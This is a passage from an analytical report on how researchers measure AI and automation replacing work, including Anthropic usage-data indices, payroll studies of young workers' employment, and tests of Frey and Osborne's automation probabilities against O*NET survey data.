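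The scores are consistent with changes in pay and employment. Between 1985 and 2019, wages in the occupations most exposed to older automation fell by about 40% relative to the least exposed. From 1980 onwards, their share of employment fell by roughly 70% relative to the least exposed. Changes in the return to education explain about a quarter of the wage effect. These results suggest that GPT-4o's scores identify occupations in relative decline, but not that machines did the share of tasks the scores indicate.

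Fan had nothing comparable to check the AI ratings against, and describes an estimate from outcomes as infeasible because most of AI's effects had yet to appear. Any measure based on income has this drawback, since replacement has to be large enough to change an industry's accounts before anyone can detect it.

### Which equipment belongs to which occupation

Researchers can also get from industries to occupations by measuring the equipment workers use. Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, estimated how much equipment workers in 327 American occupations used each year from 1984 to 2015, and how easily that equipment could replace them. Their data cover 24 types of equipment and software, from computers to medical instruments.

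No official source records how much equipment each occupation uses, so the researchers estimated it from the tools workers use. O*NET lists the tools used in each occupation today, and a text-matching program extracted a similar list from the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. The researchers then divided the national stock of each type of equipment among occupations in proportion to the number of different tools of that type per worker, multiplied by the number of workers. If 100 dental assistants each use three kinds of medical tool and 100 nurses each use one, the dental assistants get three quarters of the medical equipment, regardless of how often either group uses it.

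This crude rule works well, at least for computers. Its results correlate at 0.90 for 1984 and 0.96 for 2003 with a survey that asked people whether they used a computer at work. They match official figures for equipment by industry less well, with the correlation falling from 0.84 in 1984 to 0.48 in 2016, but those figures are themselves partly guesswork.

The rule misses replacement when it is complete. Caunedo and colleagues give the example of film projectionists, most of whom lost their work to digital projectors that front-of-house staff and managers now operate. The method assigns the projectors to those staff, so its results for projectionists don't show the machine that replaced them.

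### When cheaper equipment cuts employment

Cheaper equipment has two opposite effects on an occupation. Firms use more equipment and less labour for each unit of output, but the output also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it. If wages stay fixed, the net effect is:

Change in labour = equipment's share of costs × (demand elasticity − substitution elasticity) × fall in the price of equipment

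The demand elasticity is the percentage rise in sales when the price of the output falls by 1%. Suppose equipment makes up 30% of costs, the price of equipment falls by 10%, and the demand elasticity is 1.3.

| | Substitution elasticity of 2 | Substitution elasticity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of output | −3.0% | −3.0% |
| Output sold | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Labour per unit of output | −6.0% | −2.1% |
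| Total labour | −2.1% | +1.8% |

The same price cut therefore reduces employment in one occupation and raises it in another. Employment falls only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is higher than the demand elasticity. A substitution elasticity above 1, the usual definition of substitutes, is not enough.

Caunedo and colleagues estimated a demand elasticity of 1.34 and a separate substitution elasticity for each of nine broad groups of occupations. The last column of the table scales up their results for a 1% fall in the cost of equipment.

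| Occupations | Substitution elasticity | Change in employment if equipment costs 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 0.65 | +0.41% |
| Mechanics and transport | 0.73 | +0.57% |
| Professionals | 0.86 | +0.10% |
| Managers | 0.93 | +0.10% |
| Low-skill services | 1.32 | +0.01% |
| Sales | 1.38 | 0.00% |
| Machine operators | 1.41 | −0.02% |
| Precision production | 2.06 | −0.35% |
| Administrative services | 2.18 | −0.23% |

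These changes are much smaller than those in the invented example, largely because Caunedo and colleagues let wages adjust. They estimate that the number of people willing to work in an occupation rises by only 0.3% when its pay rises by 1%. With that figure, the example's 2.1% loss shrinks to about 0.35% and its 1.8% gain to about 0.38%. Most of the effect is on pay instead, which is another reason not to infer replacement from job counts.

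The effects are larger in their model of the whole economy, where workers also move between occupations as pay changes. In that model, cheaper equipment shifts 2.9% of American workers between occupations from 1984 to 2015, close to the 3.0% who actually moved. If every occupation had the same substitution elasticity, the figure would be 0.5%. How fast equipment gets cheaper is by itself a poor guide to changes in employment. Equipment costs fell at a similar rate in low-skill services and precision production, but the share of employment grew in low-skill services and shrank in precision production.

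The broad ranking is more reliable than the individual numbers. The elasticities for managers, professionals and technicians are clearly lower than those for sales, administrative and precision production work. But each estimate comes from 32 years of data for a single group, and the estimate for machine operators is not statistically distinguishable from 1. Caunedo and colleagues also had to assume that other technical change happens at a steady rate, because prices and quantities alone can't separate that change from firms' willingness to substitute.

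The fall in labour per unit of output is the closest of these quantities to the replaced share, but it also includes labour saved by augmentation.

National accounts are not enough to measure replacement in an occupation, because they divide income by industry and an accountant may work in almost any industry. An occupation has a wage bill, but it seldom has sales or profits of its own. Caunedo and colleagues call output and prices by occupation "inherently unobservable" and infer them from their model. Their equipment data also depend on detailed American job descriptions from two dates almost 40 years apart. Without records like these, a researcher could calculate labour's share of income in a country's insurance industry, but not how much of a claims clerk's work machines had taken over.

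## Recording what people hand over to AI

A claims clerk's exchanges with an AI system give some indication of how much of the clerk's work it has taken over. If the clerk pastes in an accident report and asks for a summary, the company that runs the system has a record of the task and of whether the clerk took the first answer or spent half an hour reworking it. This record doesn't depend on experts guessing what the technology could do or workers remembering what the job used to be like.

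Usage records are also large and quick to produce. Anthropic, the source of much of the published data, samples a million chat conversations at a time and reported on February 2026 use in March. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, criticize such records but accept that national surveys of AI use often have too few respondents in detailed occupations and provide less information about individual tasks.

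### From a conversation to a task

Claude itself does most of the sorting. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) describe asking the model set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user wanted help with work, coursework or something personal. Yin and Ogut report that a program identifies the task by matching each conversation to the O*NET task description closest in meaning.

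Usage records identify a task but not the user's occupation. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked a survey to usage records. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude for other kinds of work. If a manager asks Claude to repair a spreadsheet formula, the session may be counted under a technical occupation. Claude may have saved a colleague an hour, or it may have done a job that nobody would otherwise have done.

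Anthropic then assigns each conversation to one of five patterns, which it groups into automation and augmentation.

| Pattern | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user sends brief corrections, such as asking for a more casual email | Automation |
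| Task iteration | The user and Claude develop the work together over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

Feedback loops and task iteration can be hard to tell apart. Appel and colleagues list "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" among the words typical of task iteration, and all three would fit the email in the table.

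The labels also describe a conversation, which may be only a small part of a task. If a lawyer has Claude list the relevant cases and then writes the argument alone, the conversation is labelled directive, but the lawyer is still preparing the brief. The labels can miss replacement too. When an author asks Claude to check a chapter, the conversation is labelled augmentation, although a proofreader may have lost the work.

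### Chat and business use

Anthropic has published the split for its chat service, Claude.ai, since its first report in February 2025. The figures below come from Appel and colleagues. The two groups add up to slightly less than 100% because a few conversations fit neither.

| Date of the data | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
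| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Directive conversations account for most of the shift between automation and augmentation. Automation overtook augmentation in August 2025, possibly because people were learning to delegate, but augmentation led again within three months. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, led users to work alongside Claude again. They still see an underlying trend towards automation, because its share was higher in November than in January. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

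A trend of four percentage points is weak evidence, since each of these reports drew on a short sample and the users kept changing. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chat conversations between November and February, partly because some students were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Work therefore accounted for less than half of the conversations in both months, so the overall split reflects personal use and coursework as much as jobs.

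Coding has also been moving from chat to more automated tools. Suppose 45 of 100 chat conversations are automated and 55 augmented, and then 15 of the augmented ones move to a coding tool that works alone. The automated share of chat rises to 53% (45 of 85), even though the remaining chat users work as they did before. The automated share across both services is 60%, which can't be calculated from the chat data alone.

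Businesses mostly reach Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests directly. Appel and colleagues found that automation dominated this traffic in both August and November 2025. Office and administrative tasks rose by 3 percentage points to 13% of the traffic, which they take as a sign that firms were automating email, document processing and scheduling. By February 2026, the shares for sales outreach and automated trading had at least doubled in three months.

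Yet automation's share of API traffic fell sharply between November and February, though not necessarily because businesses delegated less. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, breaks a job into many small requests, and Anthropic's classifier labels each one as a separate task. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. The API data also contain only single exchanges, so researchers can't tell from them whether an employee later checked the answer or software sent it straight to a customer.

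The June 2026 report covers chat, Claude Code and Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks. Its main text focuses on autonomy, scored from 1 to 5 by how much Claude decides for itself, and gives no new overall split. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference was due to people delegating more in Claude Code when doing the same kind of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat and Cowork, but one human instruction in Claude Code.

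Autonomy is different from automation. Translating a document leaves few decisions to the software, so the task scores low on autonomy even when no person does any of the translating. The automation label is more relevant for measuring replacement.

### Observed exposure

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines these records with the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* to give each occupation a score, called observed exposure. The score uses Claude data from August and November 2025, and Anthropic published it in March 2026.

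A task scores zero if it has fewer than 100 work-related uses in the data or if its rating (the middle score, β) is below 0.5. For any other task:

Task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share of uses

Observed exposure = Σ (time share of task × task score)

A task that people only ever do with Claude's help therefore scores 0.5, and one they always hand over scores 1. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that the threshold of 100 uses is about 0.0025% of the traffic and that only 7.6% of the matched tasks score above zero. The time shares are Claude's estimates.

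The formula for the task score doesn't support reading the score as the fraction of a feasible task that Claude was handling in late 2025, though this is a natural reading, and Steele and Cruz (2026) say in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that the score can be interpreted this way. The table shows four invented situations for one task, data entry, whose rating is high enough to count.

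| What happens across all offices | At least 100 uses? | Automated share of uses | Task score | Part of the task AI has replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks type every entry and ask Claude to check some | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One office in 100 has Claude do all its data entry | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Half the offices have Claude do all their data entry | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Every office has another company's AI do three quarters of it | No | – | 0 | 0.75 |

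The formula does not include how much data entry people still do without Claude. Once a task has passed 100 uses, its score changes only if the mix of automated and augmented use changes, no matter how many more offices hand the task over. Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed exposure to grow as adoption spreads. It will grow when new tasks pass the threshold, but it will not capture much of the later spread, when most replacement would happen.

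The rating threshold causes a different error. A task scores zero if raters in 2023 thought a language model couldn't speed it up, even if people now delegate it to Claude every day. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, therefore warns that the measure "is not simply observed adoption". The error is probably small so far, because only 3% of recorded use fell on tasks rated zero.

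Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67.1%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Massenkoff and McCrory describe such scores as coverage, but different patterns of use can produce the same score, so 74.5% does not necessarily mean that Claude does three quarters of a programmer's job. The score could arise if all of a programmer's tasks passed both thresholds and about half of the uses were automated, or if three quarters of the working time went on tasks that Claude users always hand over and none on tasks they do with its help (augmented use). If augmented use counted for nothing instead of half, the score would drop to 49% in the first case and stay the same in the second.

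Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they had to make many such choices. They report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under the alternatives they tried, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the percentages.

Thirty percent of American workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Computer and mathematical occupations average 33%, compared with 94% on the theoretical ratings. In official projections, employment growth over the decade to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure.

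### Weighting by success

A conversation about a task doesn't mean that Claude completed it. Appel and colleagues therefore built another measure two months before observed exposure, which they call effective AI coverage:

Effective AI coverage = Σ (time share of task × Claude's success rate at the task)

The sum includes only tasks that appear in the chat data. If Claude succeeds at 80% of the invented clerk's data entry requests and 60% of the queries, and exceptions never appear, effective coverage is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.53.

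The weights change how some occupations rank. Only two of data entry keyers' nine tasks appear in the data, but one of them, reading documents and typing in their contents, takes up most of the day. Claude usually succeeds at it, so these workers have one of the highest scores. Radiologists also move up, because interpreting images and writing reports take up most of their working time. Microbiologists move down because the laboratory work that takes most of their time doesn't appear in the data, although half their tasks do.

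On Claude.ai, the average success rate was 70% for tasks that need less than a secondary education and 66% for those at college level. Claude judges its own success, which makes these rates less reliable. They also cover only requests that users chose to make. People who expect Claude to fail at a task may never ask, so its success rate across all such work could be lower.

Appel and colleagues define effective coverage as the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully, so it still measures what AI could do, even though it draws on real use. They give the example of a conversation that matches a teacher's task of lecturing. Claude may have answered well, but it is unclear whether any teacher spent less time in front of a class.

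### What the user wants and what the AI does

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) addressed part of this problem in *Working with AI* by classifying each conversation twice, once by the activity the user was trying to carry out and once by the activity the AI performed. They used conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, and matched them to O*NET's work activities, which are broader than tasks and apply across many occupations.

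Suppose a clerk asks how to set up a new office printer. The clerk's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI is teaching someone to use it. A single label could record only one of these, so a researcher needs both to see that the AI is helping with the clerk's work while doing something that an IT trainer might have done.

In 40% of conversations, the activities people wanted help with had nothing in common with the activities the AI performed. People most often wanted to gather information or write something, while the AI often acted as a coach, adviser or teacher.

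The user's goal doesn't necessarily correspond to augmentation, or the AI's action to replacement. Without the AI, the clerk might have struggled with the manual rather than called the trainer, in which case the AI didn't replace the trainer's work. If the clerk asks the AI to write a letter, writing is both the goal and the action, so the two labels can't show how much of the writing the clerk still does. Anthropic's labels are more useful in that case because they record how much the user contributed.

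### Who is in the records

Neither company's users are representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use, but 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. A low score for food preparation could mean that AI is of little use there, or that these workers rarely use Claude.

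Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of conversations matters by rebuilding an exposure score ten times, changing only the set of conversations each time. They used each version to estimate how exposure had affected American employment since 2022. Replacing consumer conversations with business ones reversed the sign of the estimate in every data release that included both. When they reweighted occupations to match each one's share of the workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 42% with Copilot data and by 93% with Claude data, and the Claude estimate was no longer distinguishable from zero.

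These results apply less directly to observed exposure than Yin and Ogut suggest. Their rebuilt scores multiply the ratings by each occupation's share of conversations, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory's formula uses the amount of traffic only to decide which tasks pass the threshold. An occupation with many Claude users gets more of its tasks past 100 uses, but further traffic on those tasks doesn't raise its score. Yin and Ogut's broader conclusion is still sound. Chat records are better evidence of how AI helps the people who use it than of whom it replaces, because a worker whose employer has handed the whole job to software has no reason to use a chatbot for it. Surveys also sample people who don't use AI, which is one reason they can disagree with chat records.

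### Young workers and the payroll study

If the automation label measures replacement, employers should need fewer people where automated use is common. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tested this with monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The records cover millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms through September 2025.

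They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and, for each age group, compared how employment in those occupations had changed since late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. They found no comparable decline for older workers in the same occupations.

The 16% decline is relative to other occupations. For example, if employment had gone from 100 to 94 in the exposed occupations and from 100 to 112 in the others, the relative decline would be 16%, because 94 is 16% below 112. In absolute terms, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while older workers' employment there grew by 6 to 9%. According to Massenkoff and McCrory, the decline came mainly from slower hiring, with few additional departures.

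Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used records of Claude use to separate occupations where AI mainly automates work from those where it mainly augments it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group and grew where use was most augmentative. An ordinary exposure index would have given many of these occupations similar scores. This is some of the best evidence that the automation and augmentation labels capture a difference that matters to employers, even though the boundaries between the patterns are fuzzy.

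The main alternative explanations for the decline in young workers' employment are other events from about the same time. Interest rates rose, which hurt some industries more than others, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm in the same month. A firm-wide hiring freeze would affect exposed and unexposed staff alike, so it would not explain a difference between them. The decline also remained when they excluded technology firms. Exposure had not predicted young workers' employment in earlier years, even during the pandemic.

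Remote work is harder to rule out. Junior employees are more difficult to train when everyone works from home, and the jobs people can do remotely are often the ones AI can help with. Steele and Cruz report that Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied vacancies and new hires in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025 and found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did. In their data, suitability for remote work and exposure to AI had a correlation of 0.7.

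Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their results held when they excluded occupations suited to remote work, which answers part of the objection. But suitability for remote work and exposure to AI have a correlation of 0.7, so excluding those occupations also removes many of the most exposed ones and leaves less evidence for the comparison. The researchers also caution that factors other than AI may have contributed.

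Other evidence is mixed. Using a national household survey, Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They did find that people aged 22 to 25 had become 14% less likely to start a new job in an exposed occupation, but this result was only just statistically significant. Steele and Cruz describe a study of nearly 22,000 firms, which found that the firms spending the most on AI increased their staff by 10.2% over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. Those firms spent only about $33 a month per employee, so Steele and Cruz reasonably doubt that AI caused so much growth.

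Even if AI caused the whole 16% decline, that wouldn't mean it had replaced 16% of young workers' tasks. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected better software soon, or because experienced staff with AI could do the junior work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference in pay, which suggests that employers adjust hiring before wages.

### Inside the firms that use Claude

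Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with the Microsoft study, reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, which fits the payroll results. These companies had already chosen to buy an AI product, so they may not be typical employers.

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce, for which it has records of both AI use and employment. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the junior share of the company's technical hiring fell as the use of AI agents grew. By August 2026, agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

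The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, so some of the six agent hours for every human hour went on additional output. The ratio therefore doesn't show that AI has taken over six sevenths of the company's work. The agents also created work for employees. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce, and some staff now build tools to monitor the agents instead. To calculate a replaced share from these records, Anthropic would need to know how many of the agents' hours went on work its employees used to do, and how long that work had taken them.

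## Did the occupations rated most at risk become the most automated?

Generative AI is too new for anyone to know whether forecasts of its effect on jobs will come true, but enough time has passed to check ratings of occupations' risk from older technology. Several researchers have compared these ratings with answers to O*NET's question about how automated people's jobs are. The answers cover hundreds of occupations over two decades.

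### Twenty years of reported automation

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) collected 1,505 reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They call these expert reports, although in recent years workers have supplied the answers. Each job has fewer than two reports on average, so the data are much better for comparing occupations than for following one occupation over time.

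They tried three sets of predictors. The first was pay and employment, which simple economic theory suggests should matter, presumably because a machine saves the most money where it does the work of many well-paid people. The second was two ratings that other researchers had made to predict which jobs were vulnerable to automation. The third was 251 job features recorded in O*NET.

Pay, employment and the two ratings together explained about 15% of the variation in reported automation. The best 25 O*NET features explained about 55%, and adding the other predictors raised that figure very little.

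The 15% is for the ratings, pay and employment combined, so part of it is due to pay and employment. Neither rating alone could have explained more than 15%, because adding predictors to a regression never reduces the variation it explains. Hanson's blog post *Automation* reports that the ratings predicted which jobs were more automated, but stopped improving the prediction once the 25 features were included. The experts' judgements therefore contained some information, but ordinary descriptions of the jobs already provided nearly all of it.

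The strongest single predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, as it does for someone packing bottles on a conveyor line. According to a passage from the paper quoted in another post by Hanson, *Automation As Colonization Wave*, jobs with many repeated tasks or a controlled indoor environment also tend to be more automated. Jobs that require creative thinking or physical closeness to other people tend to be less automated.

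The comparison between 15% and 55% is somewhat unfair to the ratings. Scholl and Hanson picked the 25 features out of 251 because they fitted these data. By my rough calculation, the best 25 would explain about 7% of the variation in 1,505 independent reports even if all 251 were random noise. The same workers also answered the questions about pace and automation in the same questionnaire, and someone who says their pace depends on a machine has nearly said that the job is automated. The 55% therefore shows that automated jobs have a lot in common, but not that these features could have forecast which jobs would be automated next.

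Scholl and Hanson found no sign of an automation revolution. The same job features predicted automation throughout the period, and its average level did not change significantly. They accept that respondents' standards for rating automation may have drifted, in which case automation could have increased greatly without showing up in the answers.

The features of the jobs themselves did change, becoming more suitable for automation by about a third of a standard deviation. Hanson suggests that automation spreads between neighbouring tasks. Once a machine sorts parcels, for example, they arrive at the next stage in a standard order, which makes that stage easier to automate too. This is plausible, but O*NET's question covers a whole job, so the answers can't show which task a machine took over first.

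Increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. Only one of six estimates was statistically significant, and it suggested that employment grows with automation. Scholl and Hanson conclude that workers have little to fear even if an automation revolution comes.

I think that goes too far. Random errors in the reports would hide real effects, and an average near zero can conceal effects in opposite directions. In Autor and Thompson's study, automation was followed by higher pay and fewer jobs for accounting clerks, but lower pay and more jobs for inventory clerks. Still, the result seems stable. In a 2025 note added to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson says Scholl found little difference after including five more years of data.

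### Frey and Osborne's scores against a simple baseline

In *Predicting Job Automation*, Sampson (2024) tested Frey and Osborne's probabilities separately. He compared automation scores from the 2011 and May 2023 O*NET databases for 397 occupations that O*NET had surveyed again since 2016. He also tested his own rival model, which predicts less automation in jobs that require more creativity and interpersonal skill. The table shows how much of the variation each predictor explained.

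| Predictor | Automation in 2023 | Change since 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Sampson's model | 11.5% | 0.1% |
| Automation in 2011 | 45.9% | 27.1% |

Occupations' automation scores in 2011 predict their 2023 scores far better than either model does. The 2011 scores alone explain 45.9% of the variation in 2023. Adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities raises this only to 47.7%, and adding Sampson's model raises it to 48.2%.

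On O*NET's scale from 1 to 5, occupations that Frey and Osborne thought almost certain to be automatable scored about 0.43 points higher in 2023 than those they thought almost impossible to automate. But their probabilities do not predict the change in scores from 2011 to 2023 at all, so the gap must have been about the same in 2011. The occupations they rated most at risk seem to have been more automated already.

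Errors in the workers' answers make every predictor look worse than it is. But even if all the disagreement between the two surveys were error, correcting for it would raise the 10.5% only to about 16%.

### How noise can look like catching up

Sampson was surprised to find that for each extra point an occupation scored on automation in 2011, its later change in score was about 0.4 points lower. Sampson suggests that the easiest automation had already happened in the highly automated jobs, or that AI was starting to do skilled work that machines had not done before.

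Noisy answers could produce the same pattern even if no job changed. In a hypothetical group of eight occupations, four have a true automation level of 2 and four have a true level of 3, and none changes between two surveys. Each survey rates each occupation half a point too high or too low, and each of the four possible combinations of errors across the two surveys occurs once at each true level.

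| Score in first survey | Number of occupations | True level | Average score in second survey | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 2 for two, 3 for two | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

Occupations with the lowest scores in the first survey appear to become more automated, and those with the highest appear to become less automated. An occupation scores 1.5 only if the first survey's error was downwards, and the next survey's error is as likely to be upwards as downwards. For each extra point in the first survey, the change in an occupation's score is half a point lower, which is a stronger link than the one Sampson found.

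Errors could explain all of Sampson's result only if they made up about 40% of the variation in the 2011 scores. Error certainly contributes, because the 2011 averages come from about 32 people per occupation, and in one case from only 13. But errors of a constant size would leave the spread of scores unchanged, and Sampson's figures imply that it narrowed by about 11%. So either some occupations really caught up, or the later surveys were more precise.

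Noise also weakens the one result that favours Frey and Osborne. Among occupations with the same score in 2011, those they gave a higher probability had slightly higher scores in 2023. In the example, two of the four occupations that first score 2.5 have a true level of 3, and their later scores average 3. A rating that was higher for those two only because they were already more automated would appear to have predicted a rise.

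### Falling scores and change within occupations

In Sampson's data, reported automation fell in 243 of the 397 occupations and rose in 151, with an average decline of 0.12 points. American workplaces seem unlikely to have removed machines on this scale. Sampson offers two better explanations. People may no longer count familiar technology, such as a word processor, as automation. Highly automated jobs may also have disappeared, leaving nobody in them to answer the survey.

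*Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020) found a similar decline using O*NET surveys centred on 2005 and 2015. Across 371 occupations, which cover about 60% of American employment, the share of workers who called their jobs highly or completely automated fell from 17.4% to 14.3%.

They divided this fall of 3.1 percentage points into three parts:

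Total change = Σ (2005 employment share × change in automation) + Σ (2005 automation × change in employment share) + Σ (change in automation × change in employment share)

The sums run over all the occupations. The first part is change within occupations, and it comes to −2.9 points. The second is the effect of workers moving between occupations, which comes to −0.6. The third captures the combination of the two and adds 0.3. (The parts don't sum exactly because of rounding.)

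This limits how much the disappearance of highly automated occupations can explain, but highly automated jobs within an occupation may still have disappeared. If a bank closes its most automated processing centre and keeps clerks in branches, the remaining clerks will report less automation, and Freeman and colleagues' method will count this as change within the occupation.

Drifting standards are also a likely cause. Freeman and colleagues cite a count of software used at work, which rose from 12.5 categories per occupation in 2015 to 15.8 in 2018. About 90% of that increase happened within occupations. More software does not necessarily replace more work, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a real decline in automation.

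As with automation, change within occupations outweighed movement between occupations for 222 of the 244 survey measures that Freeman and colleagues examined, including how often people speak in public and how much they need to know about computers. A rating based on one fixed description of each occupation leaves out most of this change. Frey and Osborne's probabilities, for example, use job descriptions from 2010.

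All three studies use the same O*NET question, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent surveys would be. If American workers have gradually changed what they mean by "automated", all three studies will have the same error.

### Did the jobs at risk disappear?

Employment figures don't depend on what workers mean by automation. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with employment growth in 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018. The probabilities explained 2.4% of the variation in growth. Employment grew by about 13% in occupations with a probability near zero and by about 6% in those with a probability near one.

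That difference is in the expected direction, but an older, simpler classification did better. When Coelli and Borland also sorted occupations by whether the work was routine and whether it was manual or mental, the difference associated with Frey and Osborne's probabilities shrank from 6.6 to 2.7 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Employment in routine mental work, such as office administration and sales, grew by about 1%, against 11 to 12% in the other groups.

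The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* found a wider gap across 21 countries over ten years. Employment still grew by 6% in high-risk jobs, but it grew by 18% in low-risk ones. The ratings therefore help somewhat in predicting which occupations will grow slowly, but this doesn't show that machines caused the difference.

Some individual predictions look poor. Frey and Osborne classed personal care aides as high-risk, but the number of aides in the United States rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. An ageing population could produce such growth even if machines took over part of the work, so the increase doesn't prove that Frey and Osborne misjudged what machines could do.

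Reported automation is an even weaker guide to employment than the ratings. Freeman and colleagues found that an occupation's level of automation in 2005 explained less than 1% of the variation in how its share of employment changed over the next decade. This fits Scholl and Hanson's finding, although theirs concerned increases in automation rather than its starting level. An article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics found little sign that job losses had sped up since 1999 in occupations that writers on automation often cite as examples, or that they would speed up under the official projections to 2029.

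### Is past automation the wrong test?

Defenders of the ratings can reply that these tests don't measure what Frey and Osborne set out to rate, which was what new technology could do. Frey and Osborne asked about the latest computer-controlled equipment and told their experts to assume that plenty of data would be available. Coelli and Borland acknowledge that Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, and that they described potential replacement "over some unspecified number of years". The ratings could therefore be accurate about future machines even if they have no connection with the machines of 1999.

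This is a good defence of the ratings against Scholl and Hanson's findings. Most of the period they studied came before Frey and Osborne first circulated their paper in 2013, and much of the automation they measured was mechanical. Their results show that the ratings did little to help explain existing automation, but the ratings weren't meant for that purpose.

The defence is weaker against Sampson, whose later surveys date from 2016 to 2023. Frey and Osborne suggested a horizon of "perhaps a decade or two" and said their probabilities could serve as a rough timeline, with the highest-rated occupations automated first. If so, the gap in automation between high-rated and low-rated occupations should have begun to widen by now, but it didn't widen between 2011 and 2023. The noise in O*NET's answers could hide a small widening, but probably not the start of a change expected to put 47% of American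 jobs at high risk.

More than thirteen years have passed since 2013, and the second decade could still turn out differently. Sampson's data end six months after the release of ChatGPT, so they capture almost none of the effect of generative AI. Even rapid automation by generative AI would not necessarily prove Frey and Osborne right. They expected creative and social intelligence to protect jobs, but language models can now do a good deal of writing, design and conversation. Their ranking succeeds only if the occupations they rated most at risk are the ones that become most automated, and the newer ratings mostly give high scores to different occupations.

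Advances in robotics might do more to make Frey and Osborne's ranking accurate. They argued that the need for dexterity would hold automation back, but Coelli and Borland found that Frey and Osborne's probabilities are higher, on average, for occupations that need more manual dexterity. If robots become good at handling awkward objects, some of those high probabilities could prove right, though for a reason that contradicts the original argument.

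### Different technologies, different rankings

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) show how far the ratings disagree. They had nine language models judge how much generative AI could speed up 44 kinds of task in 25 groups of occupations, and combined the results with British workers' reports of how important each task was in their jobs. They then compared this index with nine older scores. All but one of these appeared earlier in this report. The other is a 2018 score by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock for how well a job's tasks suit machine learning, the technique of training software on examples.

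| Older score | Rank correlation with the new index |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's automation probability | −0.58 |
| Webb's robot score | −0.47 |
| Webb's software score | −0.01 |
| Suitability for machine learning | 0.21 |
| Webb's AI score | 0.31 |
| Felten and co-authors' language model score (2023) | 0.75 |
| *GPTs are GPTs*, rated by GPT-4 | 0.75 |
| *GPTs are GPTs*, rated by people | 0.76 |
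| Felten and co-authors' AI score (2021) | 0.80 |

How well an exposure score agrees with the new index depends largely on the technology it covers. Scores for robots and older automation rank workers in roughly the reverse order of the new index, while scores for language models and similar AI rank them in much the same order. Frey and Osborne's probabilities have a correlation of −0.58 with the new index, whereas pure noise would give a correlation near zero. The two therefore differ systematically, mainly over whether professional work that involves a lot of reading and writing is safe.

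Even when exposure indices are negatively correlated overall, nearly all of them may rate the same group of occupations as exposed. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, score high in Frey and Osborne's index, and clerical jobs score high in the ILO's index of generative AI.

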